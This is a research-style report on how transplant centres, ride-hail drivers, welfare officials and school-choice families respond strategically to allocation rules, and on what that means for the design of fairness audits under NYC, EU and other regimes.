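Heart allocation gave transplant centres an unusually direct way to respond. Until 2018, adults waited in three tiers, and by 2014 more than half of transplants went to patients in the top tier. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024), a review of the policy, cites waiting-list death rates in that tier ranging from 4.8 percent for patients with an infected implanted pump to 35.7 percent for those on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

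On 18 October 2018 the OPTN introduced six tiers, called statuses. Patients on ECMO went into status 1. Those with a balloon pump or another temporary pump generally went into status 2, and those on high doses of heart-strengthening drugs into status 3. Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump, who had become much safer as the technology improved, went into status 4.

The policy ranked patients by their treatment because doctors give the most intensive support, such as a device, to the sickest patients, but the centre chooses the treatment. The committee that designed the policy considered a score like the one used to allocate livers, but abandoned it because it would have taken too long to develop and device technology was changing quickly. The policy did require evidence of heart failure for some listings, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90, but there were no standard criteria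 for when to start a patient on a device.

The registry had tested the plan on its simulator (*Thoracic Simulation Allocation Modeling (TSAM) of a 6-Tier Allocation Strategy*, 2016). That simulator can't represent a centre changing a patient's treatment in response to the new rule.

A balloon pump sits in the body's main artery and inflates and deflates in time with the heartbeat. The share of heart recipients who had one while they waited rose from 7.0 percent before the policy to 24.9 percent after it.

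Some of this rise would have happened even if doctors had not changed any treatments, because the policy moved patients with pumps up the list. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and 600 hearts, and 80 of the patients have pumps. If pumps don't affect priority, about 8 percent of the hearts go to patients with pumps. If the policy puts all 80 first, they get 80 of the 600 hearts, or 13 percent. If centres then give pumps to 40 more patients, the share reaches 20 percent. Of the 12-point rise, 5 points come from the new ranking and 7 from the additional pumps.

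Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, separated the two by looking at patients when they joined the list. They made a static forecast for people who joined between December 2017 and April 2018 by working out which of the new statuses each would have had, given the treatment they actually received. They then compared this forecast with the statuses of people who joined in the same months a year later, under the new policy.

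Status 2's share of new listings was 14 percentage points higher than expected, and the shares of statuses 3, 4 and 6 were lower. The share of listings with balloon pumps rose by 4 points, while the share with low-dose drugs fell by 18. These figures exclude any pumps that doctors inserted after patients were listed.

Changes in the patients are unlikely to explain this. *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* (Ran, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared longer periods and found that centres listed 25.5 percent of patients in statuses 1 and 2, against an expected 7.0 percent. The number of new patients had hardly changed. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 91 of 96 centres still listed significantly more people at high priority than expected. Extra donors can't directly explain this either, because centres list patients before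 anyone offers them a heart.

### Medical and strategic reasons

There was evidence of strategic treatment even under the old tiers. UChicago News' *Why some hospitals don't prioritize sickest heart transplant patients* quotes Parker as saying that centres with many nearby competitors were much more likely to overtreat patients to get them into the top tier. The number of nearby competitors shouldn't affect how much treatment a patient needs. UChicago Medicine's *Hospitals given latitude to select heart transplant candidates*, a report on the same research, warns that the six tiers don't account for how hospitals will probably adapt.

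Devices generally don't much help patients with rarer conditions, such as abnormally stiff or thickened heart muscle, so the policy gave these patients status 4 without one. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* finds that most had status 4 when they joined the list but tended to have status 2 by the time of transplant, apparently because they received balloon pumps. Their transplant rates rose. If centres were gaming the rule here, they were doing so for patients it served badly.

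The shift also has medical reasons. Doctors can insert a balloon pump near the shoulder, which lets patients walk and exercise while they wait. The policy also made the main alternative less attractive. Among patients with a long-term implanted pump, the share who received a transplant within 14 months fell from 34.8 to 18.6 percent, so a doctor who cared only about her patient would have had good reason to choose a temporary device instead. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that centres may also have become more willing to list very sick patients once they expected a heart to arrive in time.

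The evidence on whether centres gave balloon pumps to healthier people is mixed. James and Smith cite a study in which recipients with pumps had similar characteristics before and after the policy, which they take as reassurance that centres were not gaming it. They also cite one in which patients who qualified for status 2 with a pump were at about the same risk as status 3 patients on high-dose drugs. The choice between the two treatments may therefore be somewhat arbitrary, yet the policy gives patients with a pump higher priority.

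Doctors' motives hardly matter for a forecast, because their treatment decisions depended on the rule whether they were gaming it or helping patients under it. Records from before 2018 therefore couldn't show what they would do.

The policy still seems to have achieved much of its purpose. White and colleagues studied high-urgency patients who weren't on ECMO and found that the share who died or became too ill while waiting fell from 19 to 7 percent. Three-year survival after transplant hardly changed, at 86 and 85 percent. Part of the fall may reflect a change in who counted as urgent. For example, the share of these patients on a ventilator when listed dropped from 7 to 2 percent, although more had balloon pumps. New sources of donors also helped, including people whose hearts had stopped before donation, who rose from 0 to 4 percent of donors.

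### Exceptions

A centre can ask for a higher status for a patient who doesn't meet the criteria but seems equally urgent. The 2018 policy was supposed to make such exceptions rarer by covering the most common reasons for them. Instead, *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of patients who joined the list with an exception rose from 3.4 to 17.8 percent. Among transplant recipients, it rose from 10.0 to 32.3 percent.

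Centres risk little by requesting a status exception. Regional boards approved almost 96 percent of initial requests, and the higher status applies as soon as the centre submits the form. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found that a quarter of patients with requests had a transplant before the board received the paperwork, which typically took three days to arrive. Boards later denied the requests of 115 people who had already received new hearts and who, by the study's estimate, had moved ahead of more than 7,000 others.

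Most exceptions may nonetheless have been justified. Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*, compared death rates on the waiting list. Patients with a status 2 exception died at about three quarters of the rate of patients who met the status 2 criteria and about three times the rate of those who met the status 3 criteria, so their risk was much closer to status 2. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were at higher risk than those who met the criteria. Coemans and colleagues conclude that high-priority exceptions are assigned to the right status and that the system needs better measures of urgency.

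So poor criteria probably explain part of the growth in exceptions. An auditor who saw only the number of exceptions could easily mistake this for gaming.

### Did the gaps widen or narrow?

The best evidence on race concerns exceptions. The counts in Golbus and colleagues' study imply that 1.4 percent of Black candidates and 4.2 percent of white candidates joined the list with an exception before the policy. Afterwards the shares were 19.7 and 16.9 percent, so the gap was still 2.8 points, but Black candidates now had the higher rate. The reversal remains after adjustment for health and other characteristics, with Black candidates' odds of an exception rising from 0.38 to 1.28 times those of white candidates.

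This probably helped Black patients, because an exception raises a patient's priority. It could also mean that the standard criteria suited them less well, so they needed exceptions more often. Overall transplant numbers don't establish whether exceptions helped. *Racial disparities in cardiac transplantation* reports that Black patients made up 25 percent of listings and 26 percent of transplants in 2019, but both shares had been rising for decades.

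*Sex-Specific Trends in Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support Use* (Cyrille-Superville, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared women with men. The first row of the table covers everyone who joined the list, at the start and end of the 2015–2023 period. The other rows cover only patients with temporary devices, before and after the policy.

| | Before: women, men | After: women, men |
|---|---|---|
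| Had a temporary device | 8.4%, 11% | 36%, 42% |
| Received a transplant | 74%, 66% | 87%, 89% |
| Died while waiting | 9.9%, 13% | 3.6%, 3.8% |

The gap in device use between women and men widened from 2.6 to 6 percentage points, but women's rate rose from 76 to 86 percent of men's. Women with devices also lost their earlier lead over men in transplants, though both sexes did better than before. One-year survival after transplant was similar for women and men before the policy and worse for women afterwards, even after adjusting for device type.

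Bias against women could explain the gap in device use, but so could women's smaller blood vessels, which make some devices riskier, or antibodies from pregnancy, which make transfusions a greater concern. Nobody has calculated what the figures for women and men would have been under the new ranking with the old treatments. Without that static forecast, an auditor can't tell how much of the change came from the rule and how much from the response to it.

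No published study appears to compare heart patients by insurance before and after 2018. *A scoping review of inequities in access to organ transplant* lists one study that found more waiting-list deaths among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and another that found no difference in transplants by insurance status.

The clearest new inequality was between hospitals. In Ran and colleagues' data, the unexpected increase in high-priority listings ranged from 4.8 percent at one centre to 50.4 percent at another. Patients at a centre that adapted little could fall behind equally sick patients elsewhere, whatever their race or sex.

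### When the monitoring changes

Procurement organisations adapt too. If an organ might otherwise go to waste, they may skip the ranking and place it directly with a centre. This *out-of-sequence* allocation was rare until 2021, when the government began to monitor more closely how many organs each organisation wasted. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, out-of-sequence allocation of kidneys rose from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023.

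The number of discarded organs also went up, which casts doubt on the claim that skipping the list was necessary to save them. Allocation may also have become less fair, since the people who benefited were typically more affluent.

In 2025 federal officials started scrutinising the skipping itself. Procurement organisations cut the rate from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026. The allocation ranking prompted neither change, so an auditor who recorded only changes in the ranking rules could not explain them.

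Centres may also respond to the reporting calendar. The registry publicly rates them on patients' survival, with reporting windows that close in April and October. Anagnostides and colleagues found a small but statistically significant rise in transplants and acceptance in May. Centres may be putting off risky operations until a new window opens, though the rise doesn't prove this.

The paper recommends basing urgency on measurements that centres can't easily influence, randomly checking device use and penalising unjustified cases, and allowing organisations to skip the list only under fixed conditions. It also argues that a continuous score would have an advantage over tiers, because a small change in treatment would no longer move a patient up a whole tier. These proposals draw on strategic classification, but the paper doesn't test them.

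### Quick to start, slow to settle

Heart centres changed their listings within about six months of the new policy. They had plenty of warning, because the policy dates from December 2016, almost two years before it took effect. An auditor who counts from a policy's first day may therefore underestimate how long participants needed to prepare.

Behaviour then kept changing. Exceptions were still increasing in 2021, and *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026) reports a dramatic increase in the use of another temporary pump, the Impella, since the policy began. To curb the use of balloon pumps, OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023) proposed that centres should normally have to show that drugs had failed before using a balloon pump or a similar device to claim status 2. The proposal covered other devices partly to stop centres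 from switching to them. The board approved the change that December.

Repeated measurement suits this pattern better than a single forecast. UNOS (2019) planned reports as often as every six months for two years, then annually until the fifth year. The first report could show the initial response, and later ones what centres did next.

This evidence doesn't show that centres learn by minimising regret. The 96 centres in Ran and colleagues' study each listed about three patients a month on average. If each listing counts as a round, the 277 rounds in the earlier Hedge guarantee would take more than seven years, yet centres responded after fewer than 20 rounds. They could read the policy and work out what it rewarded. But they didn't all adopt the same best response immediately. Some changed far more than others, and many kept adjusting for years.

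A centre's regret would also be hard to calculate. The centre may care about its patients' survival, its number of transplants, its public rating and its income, and these can conflict. The value of a pump also depends on what other centres do, because being in status 2 helps a patient less as that tier becomes more crowded. After the policy, half of all heart transplants went to patients in status 2. A surgeon who implants a long-term pump also changes that patient's options for months or years, which is much longer than one round.

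The official simulators could help with part of this calculation by estimating what a centre would have achieved under a fixed policy, such as always trying drugs first, if every other centre had behaved as it actually did. Measuring regret requires holding the other centres' behaviour fixed, even though doing so is a weakness in a forecast.

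## Ride-hailing, welfare and school places: how people responded

Heart centres are professional organisations that had almost two years to study the new tiers. Most people who depend on an allocation system have less warning and less help. Uber drivers at least make decisions often and soon see what they earn, but a family that wants a school place or public health insurance may deal with the system only once.

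### Uber drivers and fare changes

Uber sets the fare, but drivers choose their own hours. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) studied how fare changes affected drivers' pay, using weekly records from 36 US cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed the fare more than once in every city, and made deep cuts in many of them in January 2015 and January 2016.

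Hourly earnings in the study are what a city's drivers took in after Uber's fee, divided by the hours they spent carrying passengers, driving to them or waiting for requests. A simple comparison of earnings before and after a fare change would mix the effect of the fare with the season and the growth of the market. Hall and colleagues therefore fitted one equation to all the cities:

log earnings = city effect + city trend + week effect + Σ β_τ × log(fare τ weeks earlier)

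The city terms absorb lasting differences between cities and steady growth or decline in each one. The week effect absorbs anything that affects every city at once. Adding up the β values through week 8 gives the total effect of a fare change after eight weeks. The equation covers the 25 weeks after a change and the 15 weeks before it. The earlier weeks are included to check whether earnings were already drifting in cities where Uber was about to change the fare, which would mean that something other than the fare change was affecting them. Hall and colleagues found no such drift.

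In the first week after a 10 percent fare rise, hourly earnings were about 6 percent higher. By the eighth week they were only about 1 percent higher, and later estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fare cuts had similar effects in the opposite direction.

The explanation lies in *utilisation*, the share of working time that drivers spend carrying passengers. Suppose drivers receive $30 for each hour with a passenger and have one 60 percent of the time, so they earn $18 an hour. A 10 percent fare rise would lift that to $19.80 if nobody changed their behaviour. But the better pay leads drivers to work more hours, while the higher price reduces the hours that passengers travel by about 2.5 percent. As a result, in the study's long-run estimates, utilisation falls by about 7 percent, and a drop in surge pricing, the extra charge when demand exceeds supply, lowers the fare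 by about 2 percent. The drivers in the example end up earning $18.05 an hour.

Uber seems to have left this out of its own planning. Hall and colleagues cite press reports describing spreadsheets that the company used when it considered fare cuts. The spreadsheets calculated how many more trips drivers would need to keep their pay the same, but didn't forecast whether drivers would get those trips.

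The evidence that the hourly rate returned to its old level is stronger than the evidence on drivers' welfare. The 2023 paper finds that drivers worked more hours in total after a fare rise, and infers that the rise made them slightly better off. An earlier draft, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle's *Labor Market Equilibration* (2017), found the same eight-week return using data from 43 cities, but estimated with a different method that total hours fell after a fare rise. It concluded that fare cuts had made driving a better deal.

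Hall and Knoepfle were employees and shareholders of Uber, and Horton's spouse had been both. Their contract let them release the manuscript without prior review, and few outsiders could have obtained such detailed data. But the finding that fare cuts hardly affect hourly pay suits Uber, which was cutting fares, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A fairness auditor also needs each group's earnings, not only the average. Suppose men and women each work half of all hours and earn $20 an hour. After a fare rise, extra drivers crowd into the times of day when more women work. Eight weeks later, men earn $22 an hour and women $18, and each group still works half the hours. The average is back at $20, so by this measure the market has returned to normal, but women now earn $4 an hour less than men. The study doesn't compare groups of drivers, and a group that adjusts its hours slowly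 could take longer than eight weeks to settle.

The study also can't show whether drivers learn by minimising regret, because city averages don't show what any one driver earned or would have earned on another schedule. Eight weeks allows at most 56 daily decisions, fewer than the 277 rounds in the earlier worst-case guarantee, but drivers can respond to better pay without a learning algorithm, for example by working an extra evening when they notice it.

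### A poverty score in Colombia

In Colombia, others responded faster to the welfare scoring system than the people applying for help. From 1994, municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education, income and size. In urban areas, a score of 47 or less qualified a family for subsidised health insurance, and later for several other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipal staff carried out the interviews and entered the answers.

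In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Among families interviewed in 1998, far more scored just below the threshold than just above it. The table gives the estimated size of this difference at the threshold.

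| Year of interview | Jump at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1994 to 1997 | 0.02 to 0.08 (not statistically significant) |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

Real changes in poverty don't explain the jump. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which weren't used to decide anyone's benefits, and found a smooth distribution in all three.

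Most of the recorded scores match the recorded answers, so whoever lowered the scores usually changed the answers. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously repetitive answers, 97 percent of whom fell below the threshold. They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

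Some households cheated too, and there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. But a household generally had only one interview, and at first many people thought the interview alone was enough to qualify. An official dealt with thousands of families, knew the formula, and could reuse any answers that produced a low score, so one pamphlet was enough to change the results for a whole town without trial and error.

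Local politicians also had a motive, because families who gained health insurance might vote for them or their party. Before the formula came out, municipalities carried out unusually many interviews around elections. In Camacho and Conover's model, a mayor who knows the formula chooses how many scores to lower:

share of ineligible families whose scores he lowers = k × share of families above 47 ÷ cost of cheating

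Here k is larger when the election is closer and when winning is worth more. If the pamphlet halves the cost of cheating, the share doubles. This is a best-response model like the ones for loan applicants, except that the official is responding.

The data fit the model fairly well. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, although that estimate rests on only 132 observations. It was smaller where more newspapers circulated and where more community organisations could watch the officials. It was also smaller in poorer municipalities, where fewer families needed a lower score. This suggests the manipulation may have steered money towards better-off towns, though the study doesn't track where the money went.

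An audit that relied on the scores could miss all of this. Suppose 1,000 families have a true score of 50, and half of them support the mayor. Officials lower the recorded scores of 200 supporters to 45. Health insurance then goes to 40 percent of the supporters and to none of the others, although all 1,000 families are equally poor. But an auditor who compares families with the same recorded score finds no gap between supporters and others, because everyone at 45 qualifies and nobody at 50 does.

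Independent data would reveal the problem, as the household surveys did here, but wouldn't show whether every change was unfair. Camacho and Conover point out that if the formula overlooked some families in need, lowering their scores could have corrected its mistakes. But if officials mainly rewarded supporters, the money probably went to people who needed it less.

In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder for officials to aim at the threshold, but people may still try to look poor, as Indonesian households did when they guessed at a formula. Camacho and Conover cite Bottia and co-authors (2008), who found manipulation by individuals under Colombia's second system.

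### How the Boston mechanism rewards strategy

Nobody needs to falsify anything to gain an advantage in some school systems. Many cities have assigned school places with the *Boston mechanism*, which works like this:

1. Each family submits a ranked list of schools.
2. Each school looks only at the students who ranked it first. It admits them in order of priority, for example siblings of current pupils before others, until it is full. These places are final.
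3. Rejected students move to their next choice, which considers them only for places that remain. This repeats until nobody is left to consider.

Suppose three schools have one place each. Mia has the highest priority at Park, and Noah has the highest at Hill.

| Student | Favourite | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Noah | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Omar | Hill | Park | Lake |

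If all three families rank the schools honestly, Mia gets Park and Omar gets Hill. Noah loses Park to Mia, and Hill is full by the time he applies there, so he goes to Lake. He had priority over Omar at Hill but lost it by ranking the school second. If he had ranked Hill first, he would have got in, and Omar would have gone to Lake.

The main alternative is *deferred acceptance*, the Gale–Shapley algorithm with students proposing. Schools offer places provisionally, so Noah can apply to Hill in the second step and displace Omar. Families then never gain by ranking schools dishonestly, provided they can list as many as they like.

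Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modelled the Boston mechanism with *sincere* families, who report their true preferences, and *sophisticated* families, who play a best response to everyone else. The Nash equilibria produce exactly the stable matchings of an altered market in which sincere students lose priority. Each school in that market ranks sophisticated students and the sincere students who listed it first above everyone else, in their usual order. Sincere students who listed it second come next, then those who listed it third, and so on. If Noah's family is sincere, Hill in effect ranks him below Omar.

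Pathak and Sönmez also proved that sophisticated students do at least as well in the best of these equilibria as they would under deferred acceptance. Well-informed parents may therefore have good reason to defend the Boston mechanism. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues found that many of Boston's unassigned students could have got into one of their listed schools with a different strategy. An argument about how sophisticated and unsophisticated families interact was critical in the city's decision to replace the mechanism.

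The conclusion that sincere families lose depends on the model. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large markets in which many students share the same priority. They proved that many sincere and many sophisticated students can prefer the Boston mechanism, and many of both kinds can prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups may even benefit from being known to be sincere, presumably because rivals then avoid the schools those groups will rank first. An auditor therefore can't assume that the less strategic group always loses.

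### Families who misjudge their chances

Real families may also strategise and make mistakes. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, interviewed the parents or guardians of 417 students about to start high school in New Haven, Connecticut. The city used the Boston mechanism in one of the two survey years and a very similar system in the other. The researchers asked what chance of admission particular applications would have had, and compared the answers with chances calculated from the real applications and the lottery rules.

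The estimates were off by 37 percentage points on average. Families particularly underestimated how much ranking a school second could reduce a student's chances there. Only 21 percent knew that it could reduce them, fewer than if they had guessed at random among the three possible answers. Yet just 5 percent called the process difficult.

Nearly a third of applicants put a school other than their favourite first. Almost half of these families would have had a better chance at their favourite. They don't fit either of Pathak and Sönmez's types, because they were neither honest nor playing a best response.

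An equilibrium evaluation that assumes families have correct beliefs treats such mistakes as preferences. Suppose a family values Park at 10, Hill at 6 and its neighbourhood school at 0. It believes its chance of admission is 10 percent at Park and 60 percent at Hill, so it lists only Hill, which has an expected value of 3.6 compared with 1 for Park. The true chances are 50 percent at Park and 40 percent at Hill, so applying to Hill is worth 2.4, while applying to Park would have been worth 5.

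An analyst who sees only the application and assumes that the family knew its chances would conclude that the family values Hill at least 1.25 times as much as Park, since Hill would otherwise be the worse application. The analyst would therefore miss the family's loss of 2.6 and overrate a system that encourages such mistakes. Inferring advertisers' values by minimising regret has the same weakness.

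Kapor and colleagues measured how much this matters by estimating the effect of a switch to deferred acceptance twice, once using the survey evidence on beliefs and once assuming that families already knew their chances and were in equilibrium. They measure welfare in miles, so a gain of 1 is worth as much to a family as having its school one mile closer. The figures below for the two groups are calculated from the study's overall average and its estimated difference between them.

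| Effect of switching | All families | Students from poorer areas | Students from the best-off fifth of areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using families' actual beliefs | +3.9 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| Assuming correct beliefs | −1.8 | −1.9 | −1.3 |

If the auditor assumes that families had correct beliefs, the switch harms both groups, and poorer students more, but with the beliefs families actually held, both groups gain, and poorer students gain more. The reversal of the average effect is well supported. The difference between the groups is less certain because its 95 percent interval includes zero in both cases, though only just with actual beliefs.

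The interviews took place after families received their placements, so some families may have misremembered their earlier beliefs. Kapor and colleagues found little sign that placements had changed the answers, and their main result holds when they exclude respondents who misremembered their own first choice.

The gain would also depend on families hearing about the switch. In a version with lists of up to four schools, the average gain is 3.5 miles if everyone reports honestly, but 1.9 miles if half of families apply as they would have under the old rules. If all of them do, it falls to 0.4 miles, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

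Correcting everyone's beliefs under the old mechanism would have been worth about 4.5 miles, slightly more than switching to the new one. But families who had used the district's catalogue, website, school fairs or counsellors made errors about as large as those of families who hadn't. The availability of information is therefore not a good enough reason for an auditor to expect families to reach the fully informed equilibrium.

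### One application per child

These families have very little chance to learn from experience. Like the Texas eighth graders, students usually apply to high school once, though a parent may go through the process again with a younger child. No-regret guarantees apply only to average regret over many rounds, so they don't limit how much a family can lose from a single bad application.

Any learning has to pass from one year's applicants to the next. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (Çelebi, 2024) models this by assuming that each cohort knows the previous year's admission cut-offs and responds to them as well as possible. If the first cohort reports its preferences honestly, and later cohorts have the same preferences and priorities, the Boston mechanism reaches the same result as deferred acceptance after a finite number of years. Each year works like one step of a slightly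 modified version of deferred acceptance.

In the example, this takes one extra year. The first cohort is honest, so Noah goes to Lake. The next year, a student in Noah's position sees that Omar got into Hill with a lower priority, and ranks Hill first. From then on, students in Noah's position go to Hill and those in Omar's go to Lake, as they would under deferred acceptance.

A child placed at a bad school in an early cohort is still there after later families have adapted. Two ride-hailing drivers who take turns in the busy zone can each make up for a bad evening, but one child's good placement doesn't compensate another child for a bad one. Averaging results across successive cohorts, as if they were one learner, would hide losses that individual families never recover. An auditor should therefore count the early cohorts' results separately, even if later ones reach a fair equilibrium.

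Cohorts' choices may also never settle. Çelebi gives an example with three students whose favourite schools are all different, so everyone could have their first choice. If one student is at first too pessimistic about getting into her favourite, the resulting cut-offs mislead the next cohort, whose choices produce cut-offs that mislead the one after. Every year one student gets their first choice, one their second and one their third, in a cycle that repeats every three years.

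New Haven had assigned school places centrally since at least 1997, and it published the rules, the number of seats and the previous year's applicant counts. After about 18 annual rounds, families on average still behaved as if ranking a school lower carried no penalty. The surveys can't show whether beliefs had improved since 1997, but they make it hard to argue that families reliably learn from earlier cohorts.

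### How long adaptation took

The three systems differ most in how often the people who adapt can act, and in what they find out afterwards.

| | Uber fares | Colombian poverty score | New Haven school places |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people act | Up to several times a day | Households generally once, officials for thousands of families | Usually once per child |
| What they see | Their own earnings, soon after working | Officials know the formula and the scores | One placement, without what other lists would have brought |
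| Who adapts | Drivers and passengers | Mainly local officials | Some families in each new cohort |
| Adaptation time | About 8 weeks for average hourly pay | Clear in 1998 interviews, growing until 2001 | Not settled after about 18 years |

These times measure different things. The Uber figure is how long average pay took to return to its old level, while the jump in Colombia's 1998 scores marks only the start of a response that grew for three more years. The New Haven entry is a lower limit, and would be meaningless if families' behavior there never settles.

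Acting often helps people adapt, but people who understand a rule can respond with almost no practice. Colombian officials had a pamphlet explaining the rule, and the Kenyan phone users who saw the scoring formula changed their behaviour within a week. Publishing a rule isn't enough if few people understand it, as in New Haven. To estimate adaptation time, an auditor should therefore ask participants how they think the system works, as well as count how often they use it.

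Waiting for behaviour to settle is practical for Uber, where an auditor could measure each group's earnings about two months after a fare change and again later to see whether the gap is still changing. In Colombia, the official scores became less reliable each year until 2001, so an auditor who waited would also have needed an independent survey. In New Haven, an auditor could have waited 18 years and still found families acting on mistaken beliefs, so a survey of those beliefs would have been more useful than a forecast of the equilibrium.

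## What audits do now, and the case for and against changing them

Audit laws mostly call for evidence of what a system has already done. They differ in how often auditors must collect it and in whether anyone can compare one year's results with the next. An auditor who tracked Uber drivers' pay for two months after a fare change, or surveyed New Haven families about their beliefs, would be doing more than these laws generally require.

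### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion. It requires an independent auditor to test the software for disparate impact on groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer can't keep using software whose last audit is more than a year old. Auditors may pool data from several employers. If there are too few records of real use, they can use "test data", which means any data other than those records.

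The rules don't require auditors to consider how applicants will respond, although the law gives applicants information that could help them adapt. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics a tool assesses. They must do so at least ten business days before using the tool, so some applicants may have adapted before they enter the auditor's data.

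A year of data can also blend early and late behaviour. If a tool has a gap of 20 percentage points in its first three months and none in the next nine, with applications spread evenly over the year, the audit will report a gap of 5 points, though the gap was never that size.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the New York audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor from 2024, and some of those successors seemed to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Even when the data were new, the two years were hard to compare because the reports didn't make clear whether the tool had changed.

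Many of the audits had more basic problems. In some, the auditor had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, and 83 percent lacked the sex or race of some applicants. The city's own worked example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. It reports an impact ratio of 0.979 for women, but if all 250 were women, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, depending on how many of them the tool selected. For many employers, collecting the missing data would probably improve the audit more than modelling adaptation would.

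Pooling can hide discrimination too. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each type of job, the pooled selection rate is 50 percent for both men and women. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study of how tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

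Enforcement has been weak. City officials checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's summary of the Comptroller's December 2025 review. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

By late 2026 the city was taking a tougher line on AI in general. In October Samuel Levine, the head of the department, stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, cites the department's larger budget and new research division and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but it should not change the kind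 of audit being done.

### Platform audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights, and undergo an independent audit every year.

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors checked users' control over recommendations and the limits on targeted advertising in the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. These checks don't measure fairness gaps between groups, but they show what auditors observe. The accounting firms EY and KPMG used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and settings, interviewing staff and repeating procedures. These methods establish whether a control exists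 and works on the day of the check, but a recommender system may behave differently a month later because it keeps learning from new data.

KPMG acknowledged that it couldn't get enough evidence on all the changes to TikTok's recommender system to determine whether users' settings had worked throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits. YouTube received a positive conclusion on its classification of minors, although its auditors published no accuracy figures. The four reports are a small sample, and their confidential annexes may contain more evidence. But if regulators treat admitted uncertainty as failure, few auditors will want to report a range of possible fairness gaps.

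### Monitoring after launch

The EU's AI Act comes closer to repeated measurement. Article 72 requires companies that supply high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Neither article specifically requires a forecast of how people will respond. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring and credit, the proposed delay would last until December 2027 at the latest.

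Meta has measured its ad delivery under court supervision. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it agreed to build a system for housing ads that compares the sex and estimated race or ethnicity of the people who see an ad with those of the audience eligible to see it. The system then adjusts delivery to reduce the differences. Court oversight was due to run until June 2026.

This kind of measurement detects some adaptation as it happens. If women start ignoring housing ads and the delivery system responds by showing them fewer, the gap will appear in the next comparison. But advertisers help determine who is eligible, so if they adapt by choosing a different audience, the benchmark changes too and the measured gap may stay the same.

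### Findings that go out of date

Researchers often audit platforms from outside by running automated accounts. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits of this kind to see whether the findings still held. They ran accounts in pairs, with one watching the recommended videos in a standard way and the other also doing something extra, such as liking certain videos or watching them for longer. Each account normally went through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

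The earlier audits found that following a creator influenced recommendations most. In early 2025, more than three and a half years after the first of those audits, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. Two accounts that behaved identically also saw videos that were less alike than before, with average similarity falling from 35 percent to 10 percent. Mosnar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of their own tests within a short period, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences.

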